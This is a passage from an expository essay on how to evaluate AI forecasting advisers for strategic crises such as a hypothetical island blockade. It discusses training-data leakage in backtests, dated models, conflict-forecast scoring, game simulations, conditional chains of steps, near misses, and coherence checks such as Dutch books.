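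They explain this pattern with a simple formula. Suppose that an honest forecast would be h, the outcome is y (1 or 0), and leaked knowledge moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome. The new forecast is (1 − w)h + wy, and its Brier score is (1 − w)² times the honest one. If the adviser's honest forecast of the blockade is 2% and w is 0.3, a backtest will show a forecast of 31%, and the Brier score will fall from 0.96 to 0.47. If w is 0.5, the forecast becomes 51% and three-quarters of the penalty disappears. A faint memory can thus turn a missed blockade into an apparent warning. In a crisis that ended quietly, the same memory would hardly change the score, because 2% was already close to the outcome. Leakage therefore flatters an adviser most on surprises, which are the cases a warning system exists to catch. (In the experiment, the formula overstated the gain on the hardest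 questions, but the gain was still largest there.)

Auditors usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer, yet four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061. A model legitimately has more information about the period around its cutoff, and that information then goes stale. They proved that backtest scores alone cannot separate this effect from memorised outcomes, however many questions the test includes.

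The examiner needs an outside reference to detect leakage. One option is to look for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the model's cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to compare the model with one that cannot have seen the outcomes and whose knowledge becomes outdated at the same rate. Zhang and Stadie used the first approach, with archived live forecasts as the comparison, and found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. They found no significant leakage in five models with the second approach, but that test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

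Telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instructed nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 and tested them on more than 470 questions. Some questions had been settled before every model's knowledge cutoff and the rest after every cutoff. If the instruction had fully worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups. It closed only 48% of the performance gap between them overall. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because heavy news coverage makes those outcomes harder to suppress.

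Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. Among models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of explanations did not mention later events, yet those models had a larger remaining gap (0.097) than the others (0.067).

Outdated knowledge or harder questions could explain part of these gaps, as Zhang and Stadie's argument implies. A more convincing comparison tested two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, had 0.204, although it was slightly better on questions that neither could have seen. DeepSeek may have benefited from more recent background knowledge as well as from knowing the outcomes, but the models had been told to ignore both. An examiner therefore cannot rely on such an instruction to stop a model from using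 what it knows.

### Models trained only on old text

A cleaner approach is to train a model only on text written up to a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a family of small models with annual cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 4 billion parameters, whose language comprehension approaches that of small ordinary models. Other models have much earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on text from 1700 to 1913, and *Introducing talkie* describes one with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931. In principle, an examiner could ask the 1913 model about the coming of the First World War and the pre-1931 model about the coming of the Second.

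So far these models have too little knowledge to be good strategic advisers. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about major events from before their cutoffs. The best version of the 1913 model gave the correct year and details for 6.2% of the events, and talkie did so for 34.5%. Text from after a model's cutoff can also still leak into its training data. The 1913 model had some information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because its training data included later volumes of journals. Library records can date a whole journal by the year it began.

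He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, describe the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound. If a dated model foresaw a crisis, the crisis was foreseeable from the text available at the time, but if it did not, a stronger system might have. The ministry does not learn in either case whether its own adviser is calibrated. A small dated model would probably also make a poor comparison for detecting leaks in a large model. When Zhang and Stadie replaced their matched comparison model with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimated leakage in their main test rose to 0.055, although the matched comparison had shown no significant leakage.

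### A war forecast as it unfolded

A model cannot remember the outcome of a crisis that began after its training, so Li, Li and Zhou chose the 2026 Middle East war. They tested five models at 11 moments from 27 February to 6 March. For each moment, they collected articles that international news outlets had already published, from 158 for the first to 1,787 for the last, and gave the models as many of the latest as would fit. Each model analysed the situation and gave a probability for each question. The researchers then compared the answers with what had happened by the time of writing, allowing at least a week for events to unfold.

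On 27 February, the day before US and Israeli strikes began, the models put the chance of a direct US strike on Iran at between 75% and 90%. That was a good forecast, but the articles described an extraordinary military build-up and quoted a source who put the chance of military action at 90%. Without human forecasts made from the same articles, it is hard to tell whether the models did better than people would have.

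The models' average score across all 42 questions was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and always answering 50% would earn 0.5. The score is 1 minus the average distance between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule because the distance is not squared. Li, Li and Zhou acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the score, and they treat the numbers as secondary to the models' reasoning. All 42 questions concern one war, so they carry much less information than 42 unrelated questions would.

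The low probabilities are even harder to judge. On 2 March, the models answered a question about whether anyone could use nuclear weapons in the conflict. Their scores imply probabilities of 3%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 15%. Nobody had used one by the end of the study, which favours 3% over 15% by only 1.14 to 1, even though that fivefold difference would matter greatly to a government planning for a nuclear attack.

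The articles also show signs of leakage. In an answer for 28 February, Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader, which Li, Li and Zhou date to 3 March. In another answer for 28 February, the model was supposed to forecast whether Iran would retaliate, but it listed Iranian missile strikes on US bases as already reported and gave retaliation a 95% chance. News sites had probably updated the articles after publication. So even for a new crisis, an examiner should save copies of the pages as they appear.

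### Pooling similar cases

Conflict researchers get larger samples by treating every country in every month as a case. VIEWS, a conflict early-warning project, runs forecasting challenges this way. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), one of the entries, explains that teams had to forecast monthly battle deaths from July 2024 to June 2025, for either whole countries or small squares on a map, before the outcomes were known. With about 190 countries, one year gives more than 2,000 outcomes.

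The teams gave a range of possible death tolls with probabilities, and the organisers used three scores, all of which are better when lower:

- The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to numbers. For every possible death toll, it takes the forecast probability that the actual toll will be no higher, squares the difference between that and the truth (1 or 0), and adds up the results.
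- The ignorance score is the log score with its sign reversed.
- The interval score penalises wide ranges, and adds a further penalty when the outcome falls outside the range.

Peace is so common that a forecast of no deaths anywhere scores well. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a benchmark that forecast zero deaths in every map square beat one based on recent violence on two of the three scores. It did slightly worse on the ignorance score, the most sensitive of the three to small probabilities.

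These averages mix long-running wars with new ones, but a warning system needs to predict onsets, the months when fighting starts after a period of peace. One way to score onsets is to drop the countries already at war and count each month in the remaining countries as a "yes" if fighting begins and a "no" otherwise. Suppose that 10,000 such months include 50 onsets. Forecasting 0% for every month gives an average Brier score of 0.0050, and forecasting the base rate of 0.5% gives 0.00498. A much better forecaster assigns a 10% chance to 200 of the months, 20 of which have onsets, and 0.3% to the rest. She has found 40% of the onsets in 2% of the months, but her Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.0048. Her total log score beats the base-rate forecaster's by about 46 nats, which is overwhelming evidence that her forecasts are better if the months are independent.

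They are not independent, because wars last for months and spread to neighbours. A blockade might also kill nobody, in which case a system that counts battle deaths would record peace. The ministry therefore needs its own list of past blockades, and the base rate it gets will depend heavily on the reference class. The counts below are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Reference class | Blockades | Base rate | 95% range |
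|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile neighbours, any 90-day period | 8 in 16,000 | 0.05% | 0.02% to 0.10% |
| Island disputes, any 90-day period | 6 in 1,500 | 0.4% | 0.15% to 0.9% |
| Island disputes with forces on alert | 4 in 100 | 4% | 1% to 10% |
| Island disputes with a fleet already at sea | 3 in 12 | 25% | 5% to 57% |

The minister's fleet should sail only if the risk exceeds 3.3%, so the minister would keep it in port based on either of the first two classes and send it based on either of the last two. The adviser's 2% is compatible with the third class and the rival's 20% with the fourth, so the two forecasters may disagree mainly about which class the crisis belongs to.

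The narrowest class fits best, but its base rate is also the least stable. If historians had overlooked another 12 fleets that sailed and went home quietly, the rate would be 12.5% instead of 25%. If one of the nine failures was a campaign of ship inspections that some would call a blockade, counting it as one could raise the rate to 33%. Changes like these would hardly affect the first class.

The ministry can also combine a narrow class with a wider one by adding imaginary cases to the narrow class at the wider class's rate. Twenty imaginary cases at 4% add 0.8 of a blockade, so the estimate for a fleet at sea becomes 3.8 in 32, or 12%. With 100 imaginary cases, it becomes 7 in 112, or about 6%. The number of imaginary cases is a matter of judgement, but the examiner can test that choice by applying the same rule to other kinds of dispute and scoring the results. Unlike a language model,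 a formula contains no memory of how those disputes ended, although the person who chose its inputs may remember.

### Worlds that can be replayed

In a computer game, an examiner can measure the probability of an event that would be a one-off in real life. The examiner saves the game, replays it many times from that point with different random numbers, and counts how often the event happens. If a blockade follows in 200 of 1,000 replays, its probability in that position is about 20%.

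Replaying a simulated world many times removes most of the luck from scoring. The examiner then knows the true probability closely enough to calculate the forecaster's error directly, instead of grading the forecast against one chance outcome. A hundred replays are enough to tell a 2% chance of a blockade from a 20% chance, because they should produce about two blockades in the first case and twenty in the second. Measuring a 2% chance to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 replays.

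The Forecasting Research Institute has started using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. Alexander reports that the institute liked the game partly because researchers can observe the whole distribution of outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the first version. Forecasters receive a report on the game at turn 60, with maps, tables and a history of events. They then answer questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities. Examiners can also change one thing in a saved game and play on, which lets them score forecasts conditional on a policy.

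The published scores compare each forecast with a single continuation of the game, and Lee, Merrill and Karger list scoring against many replays as future work. The benchmark's 4,655 yes-or-no questions come from only 11 worlds, so the warning about many questions on one crisis applies here too.

In the main comparison of nine models, all from 2025, average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average across the nine was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. On the most distant questions, the models did worse on average than someone who answered 50% every time, which would score 0.25. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about the current state of the game, so poor reading was not the cause.

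A related analysis tested the models' estimates of bad outcomes. For each civilisation's treasury, the models estimated a level that it had only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, the treasury fell below that level about half the time. This kind of error matters in a blockade forecast, and researchers can find it in a simulation without waiting for real disasters.

A bad result of this kind is a reason to distrust an adviser's low probabilities elsewhere, since the game has fixed rules and the report is accurate. A good result is less informative because Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, and Lee, Merrill and Karger warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. Across 30 models, game scores had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions. That suggests some shared skill, but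 doing well on those questions mostly takes looking up figures and extending trends.

### Why wargames do not test calibration

Language models also act as players in simulated crises. In a 2024 study of escalation risks, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models control eight imaginary countries and recorded how often they built up arms, made threats or attacked one another. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* also examined the actions models chose in crisis exercises. Foreign-policy benchmarks present a written scenario and record which response a model recommends, for example talks or force.

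These exercises can show that a model tends to recommend escalation, which a government should know before taking its advice, but they don't test the model's probabilities. If a model playing the threatening state orders a blockade in 30 of 100 games, the 30% is how often that model orders a blockade under those instructions. It is a forecast only if someone uses it as the chance that the real state will impose a blockade, and it must then be scored against real events like any other forecast.

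An examiner could test an adviser's calibration with a wargame in which AI models play out a government's threat against an island. Before play begins, the examiner would ask the adviser how likely the game is to end in a blockade, then run it several hundred times to see how often it does. This would measure how well the adviser predicts the models playing the game, but we still wouldn't know whether those models behave like the real government.

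## Breaking a forecast into assumptions that can be checked

A government usually gives some sign of its intentions before it blockades an island, such as whether it calls up reservists or moves its ships. If an adviser gives a probability for each stage on the way to a blockade, an examiner can score those forecasts as the crisis unfolds and see where they differ from a rival adviser's.

### The blockade as a chain

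Suppose the adviser's 2% is the product of three probabilities: a 20% chance that the state will mobilise its forces, a 25% chance that it will decide to use force if it mobilises, and a 40% chance that it will choose a blockade over, say, a missile strike or a landing if it decides on force. The rival's probabilities are 50%, 80% and 50%, which multiply to 20%.

| Step | Adviser | Rival | Likelihood ratio if it happens | Likelihood ratio if it does not |
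|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation | 20% | 50% | 2.5 to 1 for the rival | 1.6 to 1 for the adviser |
| Decision to use force, given mobilisation | 25% | 80% | 3.2 to 1 for the rival | 3.75 to 1 for the adviser |
| Blockade, given that decision | 40% | 50% | 1.25 to 1 for the rival | 1.2 to 1 for the adviser |

If all three steps happen, the ratios multiply to 10 to 1 (2.5 × 3.2 × 1.25), the same as the blockade gives on its own. Splitting the forecast therefore adds no evidence about the final event, but it does show which assumption contributed most to that ratio. The two forecasters nearly agreed on the last step and disagreed most on the second, where the adviser gave a mobilised state only a 25% chance of using force. One decision to use force doesn't refute that forecast, but the examiner now knows to test it on other mobilisations. These are more common than blockades, and if they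 are comparable, about five are enough on average to favour either 25% or the other forecaster's 80% by 20 to 1.

The evidence also arrives earlier. A minister who began with 10% credence in the rival's model would raise it to 22% on mobilisation, 47% on the decision and 53% on the blockade, so most of the evidence against the adviser would arrive before the blockade began. The minister can also use the chain to decide when to act. Once the state has mobilised, the adviser's own estimate of the chance of a blockade is 25% × 40%, or 10%, which is three times the 3.3% at which sending the fleet becomes worthwhile. From then on, both forecasts support sending the fleet, provided that it can still arrive in time.

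Most disputes end without a blockade, and here the chain does add evidence:

| How the 90 days end | Adviser | Rival | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mobilisation | 80% | 50% | 1.6 to 1 for the adviser |
| Mobilisation, but no decision to use force | 15% | 10% | 1.5 to 1 for the adviser |
| A decision to use force, but no blockade | 3% | 20% | 6.7 to 1 for the rival |
| Blockade | 2% | 20% | 10 to 1 for the rival |

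If the state mobilises and then draws back, the mobilisation favours the rival by 2.5 to 1 and the lack of a decision to use force favours the adviser by 3.75 to 1, which gives a net 1.5 to 1 for the adviser. An examiner who looked only at the final question would find 1.225 to 1 for the adviser and miss both errors. The adviser underestimated the chance of mobilisation, and the rival was far too sure that mobilisation would lead to war. If the state decides on force but chooses a missile strike, the final question still favours the adviser by 1.225 to 1, but the full chain favours the rival by nearly 7 to 1.

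If the rival is right about every step, each dispute now yields 0.56 nats of evidence on average instead of 0.30, and reaching 20 to 1 takes five or six disputes instead of ten. If the adviser is right, reaching that ratio takes about nine instead of twenty. The extra evidence is about the forecasters' views on how disputes develop, so it bears on the 2% only if that figure was derived from those steps.

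### Choosing the steps

The second step is a poor one because cabinets decide on war in private. Suppose that the state mobilises, no blockade follows, and nobody outside the government ever learns whether it decided to use force. The examiner can then compare only the combined probabilities of mobilisation without a blockade, which are 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% for the adviser and 0.50 × 0.60 = 30% for the rival. This favours the rival by 1.7 to 1. If the examiner had known that the government had not decided to use force, the same 90 days would have favoured the adviser by 1.5 to 1. Replacing the decision with an observable event, such as a formal warning to merchant ships, avoids this problem, although a government can also issue a warning as a bluff.

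The steps must cover every route to the event. The chain above assumes that a blockade cannot come without mobilisation, but coastguard vessels might start turning ships back without any call-up. The full formula adds that route:

P(blockade) = P(mobilisation) × P(blockade | mobilisation) + P(no mobilisation) × P(blockade | no mobilisation).

The first term is the adviser's 2%. If a coastguard blockade has even a 2% chance without mobilisation, the second term adds 0.80 × 0.02, or 1.6 percentage points. The total is then 3.6%, which is high enough to justify sending the fleet.

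A step should also tell the minister something about the main question. Forecasting researchers measure this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A step's value of information is the forecast's current entropy minus its average entropy once we know whether the step happened. At 2%, the entropy is 0.141 bits. Mobilisation has a 20% chance of happening and would raise the adviser's forecast to 10% and the entropy to 0.469 bits. In the simple chain, both fall to zero without mobilisation. The average is 0.094 bits, so learning whether the state mobilises removes about a third of the uncertainty. Suppose the adviser also considers a threatening speech by the president 90% likely, and the chance of a blockade would be 2.2% after the speech and 0.2% without it. Learning whether the speech happens then removes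 only 1.5% of the uncertainty. Timing also matters. A mobilisation two days before the blockade would be informative, but too late for a fleet that needs two weeks to arrive.

AI systems are not yet good at picking intermediate events that would shift a forecast. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, the models were given recent news articles and proposed one event that should be resolved within a 30-day window and shift beliefs about the answer. Another model determined when each event was resolved, and the score depended on how far the market price moved between the 24 hours before and the 24 hours after. The best models, from early 2026, only narrowly beat a baseline that picked a moment at random, and the weaker ones could not be distinguished from it. The test is harsh because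 an important event can score badly if traders saw it coming, as they often do.

People did better in a smaller exercise, though the test was less demanding. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree starts from a main question such as this and branches into earlier events, each with a new probability for the main question if that event happens. The interviews produced 75 questions about such events. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites (p = 0.025).

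That result measures what eight people expected to find persuasive, and they gave some of their answers very quickly. It does not show that they will update as they predicted, or that doing so will improve their forecasts. The method also required a team of question writers and more than 20 interviews of an hour each. A ministry could justify that effort for one island, but hardly for every dispute it watches.

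### Assumptions and warning signs in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have long asked analysts to state the assumptions behind a judgement. The CIA manager Douglas MacEachin called them "linchpins" and, according to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, wanted analysts to spell them out. In a key-assumptions check, analysts list everything that must be true for their conclusion to hold, including unstated assumptions. They then ask why they believe each item and what would show it to be wrong. A US government primer from 2009 illustrates this with the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when investigators assumed they were looking for a white man acting alone in a white van.

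For the blockade, such a check might reveal the assumption that the state would never act without mobilising first, which is why the coastguard route was overlooked. The check produces a list of assumptions, which an examiner can score once analysts give each one a probability and a date by which they will know whether it was true.

Warning indicators serve the same purpose while a crisis is under way. Analysts list in advance the signs that should appear if an attack is coming, and watch for them. A sign's value depends on how much more often it appears before real attacks than before false alarms. Suppose that armies move blood supplies to the coast before 60% of real operations and before 5% of exercises. Seeing this after mobilisation multiplies the odds of a decision to use force by 12, raising the adviser's estimate from 25% to 80%. Not seeing it lowers the estimate to about 12%. A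 sign that also appears before nearly every exercise, such as fiery editorials, should barely change the estimate, but a long list of such signs can make a routine exercise look like preparation for war.

Forecasting platforms apply the same idea through clusters of questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) breaks a broad strategic issue into "drivers" that influence its direction, and each driver into "signals", measurable events or figures that people can forecast. Staff then combine the forecasts into a report, a dashboard or an index. The approach borrows from Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, who proposed using clusters of questions to show early on which of several imagined futures was emerging. It gives officials a clearer picture of an issue, but *Issue Decomposition* contains no evidence that the combined forecast is more accurate than a direct one.

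There is also little evidence for the intelligence techniques. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes a pilot review in which reports using the techniques covered a broader range of outcomes than other reports did, but some left their key assumptions and logic unclear. The paper also concludes that US agencies did not systematically evaluate whether the techniques worked.

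A 2018 experiment by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami did measure accuracy, though for another technique, in which analysts score competing hypotheses against each piece of evidence. The analysts who used it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no set method. The researchers then cut the error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaging them across analysts.

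### Networks, long chains and many routes

A Bayesian network is a more general version of the chain, drawn as a diagram. Each event has arrows from the events that bear directly on it, and a table giving its probability for every combination of their outcomes. The blockade chain is a network with one arrow into each later step. A fuller network might add the president's standing at home, with arrows to both mobilisation and the decision to use force. When news about one event arrives, a forecaster can use the rules of probability to update the probabilities of all the others.

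Bayesian networks make assumptions visible, but a more elaborate network is not necessarily more accurate. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) used 694,442 forecasts that 9,480 people had made on 303 questions in the Good Judgment Project. The networks predicted outcomes from features such as the forecast itself and its distance from the consensus. Martin measured discrimination, meaning how often a method gave a higher score to a case in which the event happened than to one in which it did not. The best network did so about 94% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a simple weighted consensus adjusted to be more extreme. Networks in which an algorithm found links among the features did no better than a network without those links. The study did not measure calibration, and because its networks modeled features of forecasts, it did not test a chain of political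 steps.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also produce a number that is far too low. Seven steps at 80% each give 21%, but if each should have been 90%, the right answer is 48%, so underestimating every step by ten percentage points more than halves the result. A more common mistake is to forget that each probability must assume the earlier steps have happened. The adviser's figures imply a 5% chance (0.20 × 0.25) of a decision to use force at some point in the 90 days. An analyst who puts this 5% into the chain in place of the 25% will get 0.4% for the blockade instead of 2%. Someone who wants to make a disaster look unlikely can also keep adding conditions that sound necessary, since each one lowers the total.

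Adding routes pushes the other way. *CHAIN* (2026) describes a system that builds many causal chains leading to an event and combines them with a "noisy-OR" rule, which in its basic form is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The combined figure is the chance that at least one route succeeds if all the routes are independent. In one case study, the language model's own estimate was 60%, and combining 39 chains gave 99.999%. A 26% chance on each of 39 independent routes is enough to reach that figure. The system blended the two numbers into a forecast of 84%, and the event did happen. But 39 stories about how one event could happen share most of their causes, so they are not independent. A method that approaches certainty as it collects more stories would be alarming in a crisis, when there are always many to collect.

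The simplest protection is to ask for the main probability directly as well as through the steps, and to investigate any large gap between the two answers. Some leading systems break questions up anyway. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi AI's ForecastBench entry generates sub-questions before it searches for news. Its score is for the whole system, so we can't tell from it how much the sub-questions contribute.

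### Near misses as partial outcomes

Since most disputes stop somewhere along the chain, a ministry will see far more near misses than blockades. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations can learn from so few cases. They can study many sides of a rare event and hear several interpretations of it, or they can simulate experience they never had, for example by examining what nearly happened. March and colleagues caution that neither strategy is sure to produce valid knowledge. A near miss, such as a pilot avoiding a collision, is ambiguous because it is evidence both that the danger is real and that the safeguards work.

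The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has quantified the risk of near misses since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. Meltdowns are too rare to give a reliable rate, so its analysts study equipment failures and other incidents at working reactors. For each incident, they mark the failed equipment as failed in a probabilistic model of the plant, leave the remaining safeguards at their usual failure rates, and calculate the chance that the incident would have damaged the reactor core. An incident counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The analysts estimated the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

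A ministry could treat mobilisations in the same way. If the adviser's probabilities are right, 100 disputes should produce about 20 mobilisations, five decisions to use force and two blockades. Counting every mobilisation as a tenth of a blockade gives an estimate of two blockades, based on 20 events instead of two. Giving more weight to the disputes that went further would inflate the risk, because the 0.1 already allows for the mobilisations that go further. The 15 disputes that stopped at mobilisation would count 0.1 each, the three that stopped after a decision 0.4 each, and the two blockades 1 each, for a total of 4.7, more than double the right answer.

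The method works less well for governments than for reactors. Engineers can start a pump thousands of times to learn how often it fails, and the plant model uses the results of such tests. The only way to learn how often cabinets draw back after mobilising is to count the few that have faced the choice. In the example, 20 mobilisations would give a fair estimate of the first step, but only five cases would bear on the last. Near misses can therefore show that an adviser underestimates how often crises begin, but they are a much weaker check on its forecasts of how they end.

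### Checks that need no outcome

The minister can find some errors before the outcome is known. If the adviser gives a 2% chance of a blockade and, when asked separately, a 95% chance of no blockade, at least one answer is wrong, because the two must add up to 100%. A blockade within 30 days can't be more likely than one within 90. If the adviser gives 2% directly but its probabilities for the three steps multiply to 6%, the minister has two forecasts, one below the 3.3% threshold and one above it.

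Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti linked coherence to betting. Suppose an adviser gives a blockade a probability of 0.02 and no blockade a probability of 0.95, and a bettor can buy bets at those prices, each paying 1 unit if it wins. Buying both bets costs 0.97, and one of them must win, so the bettor gains 0.03 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and it exists only if the probabilities are incoherent.

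Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this into ten checks for AI forecasters and applied them to the models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed more than half of its checks on events and their opposites. A failure meant an inconsistency at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Models that failed less often also tended to forecast better. The most informative check was whether the chance of one event, times the chance of a second given the first, equalled the chance of both. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news. The check on opposites had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so it was not a reliable guide to forecasting accuracy. The study tested only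 a small number of forecasters, and stronger models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

When Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. They also noted that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. The checks can also miss important inconsistencies at low probabilities. If an adviser gives 2% to a blockade and 95% to no blockade, their formula gives a violation of 0.007, below the 0.01 that counts as a failure. The adviser would pass even if the fleet should sail at the 5% risk implied by the second answer but not at 2%.

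In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran a more complete test on 15 newer models. They asked each model 14 linked questions about a share's return on the next trading day, each in a separate session, and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. This profit ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for the most coherent model to 20% for the least coherent. Accuracy varied far less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

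In tests on one model, adding a news headline made the answers less coherent. So did irrelevant remarks, such as that the user had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%, and some remarks increased the incoherence about tenfold. An official who mentions his own gut estimate of 70% may therefore be making the answers worse. Asking all 14 questions at once removed nearly all the incoherence. This helps a ministry that needs figures that fit together, but an examiner learns more by asking the questions separately, because a model that can see all its answers can make them add up without understanding the subject any better. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) likewise treats coherence within one chat as the weaker test.

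Testing for coherence is attractive for strategic advice because it can be done before the outcome is known. Andrews and Sarkar tested forecasts of share returns ten years ahead, and a ministry could do the same with forecasts of blockades in the 2030s. But as they point out, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Likewise, an adviser that gave a blockade a 0.2% chance, with matching probabilities for its three steps, would be just as coherent as one that gave 2%. The test can prove that some of the forecasts are wrong, but passing it proves only that they could all be right together.

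Newer work suggests that repairing inconsistencies between forecasts can improve them if the repair draws on the reasons behind the forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) generated related questions for each ForecastBench question, such as its opposite and versions with stricter or looser conditions. A GPT-5.1 system forecast them all, and a smaller model trained for the purpose read the forecasts and their written reasoning, then revised the forecasts together. On questions released between May and July 2026, the average Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%, and inconsistency fell by between 82% and 90%. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed all the inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%. Averaging ten separate runs improved the score by 6.6%.

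Without the written reasoning, the trained model's gain shrank to 2.7%, so most of the benefit came from evidence that one forecast had used and another had missed. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews's solo paper, goes further and proposes penalising incoherence during training. However, errors at low probabilities barely change an average Brier score, so neither approach has yet been shown to correct a forecast of 2% that should be 5%.

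Before the outcome is known, an examiner can also check the rule that revisions should show no predictable drift. Gelman notes in *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) that a candidate's chance of winning may fall from 90% to 10%, but a method that regularly produces such swings is flawed. If a share f of 90% forecasts later fell to 10%, nine-tenths of those candidates should lose. Only a tenth of all candidates given a 90% chance should lose, so f can be at most one in nine. Similarly, at most one in ten of an adviser's 2% forecasts should climb to 20%. If a third of them do, either the early figures are too low or the later ones are too high.

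A 90-day forecast should fall a little on each quiet day, because less time remains, and jump when the fleet puts to sea. A slow decline is not drift in this sense, because only the average change has to be zero. To estimate that average, an examiner needs enough disputes to include some of the jumps.

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) looked for drift within a model's reasoning. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the first model's confidence at the start and at the end. They then fitted a straight line to see whether the starting confidence predicted the change. A positive slope means that a model tends to become surer of the answer it already favoured, whatever the evidence. They found this pattern across many models and subjects, including forecasting, and it was associated with lower accuracy where they could check the answers. *From Drift to Coherence*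 (2026) cites an earlier analysis by Falck and colleagues that also found drift in simple controlled experiments. Like the other checks, this one is easy to pass, because an adviser that never changes its mind shows no drift.

### Whether the steps produced the number

An adviser could arrive at 2% some other way and then supply three probabilities that multiply to it. The chain would be coherent, but the examiner would be testing assumptions the adviser hadn't used to make the forecast.

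Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* that models are poor at predicting which factual questions will explain the differences among their forecasts. They had models repeatedly forecast 59 basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, then prompted a model to compare the written forecasts in pairs and list the factual questions on which they differed. Separately, a model predicted what those questions would be. When the event was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, it named the company's cash reserves. The forecasts differed in how much weight they gave to a rival airline's recent bankruptcy, and cash cannot explain why forecasts differ if they all take the same view of it.

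To measure the match, Reber and colleagues sorted the predicted and actual questions into groups with the same meaning. For the basketball games, 13% of the groups contained both kinds, compared with the 39% expected if the labels were shuffled at random. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 40% and 71%. The models were small, and on the Metaculus events the predicting model had not seen the news that the forecasts used. Even so, a ministry should not simply ask its adviser for the key assumptions. It can run the forecast a dozen times and compare the reasoning. This comparison will miss any assumption that every run shares, which might include the belief that no blockade can come without mobilisation. A rival forecaster or a key-assumptions check is more likely to catch such an assumption.

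The examiner can also test directly whether the three steps produced the 2%, by telling the adviser to suppose that the state has mobilised and asking again for the chance of a blockade. If they did, the answer should be close to 10%. If the answer barely changes, the adviser listed the steps without using them to reach its forecast.

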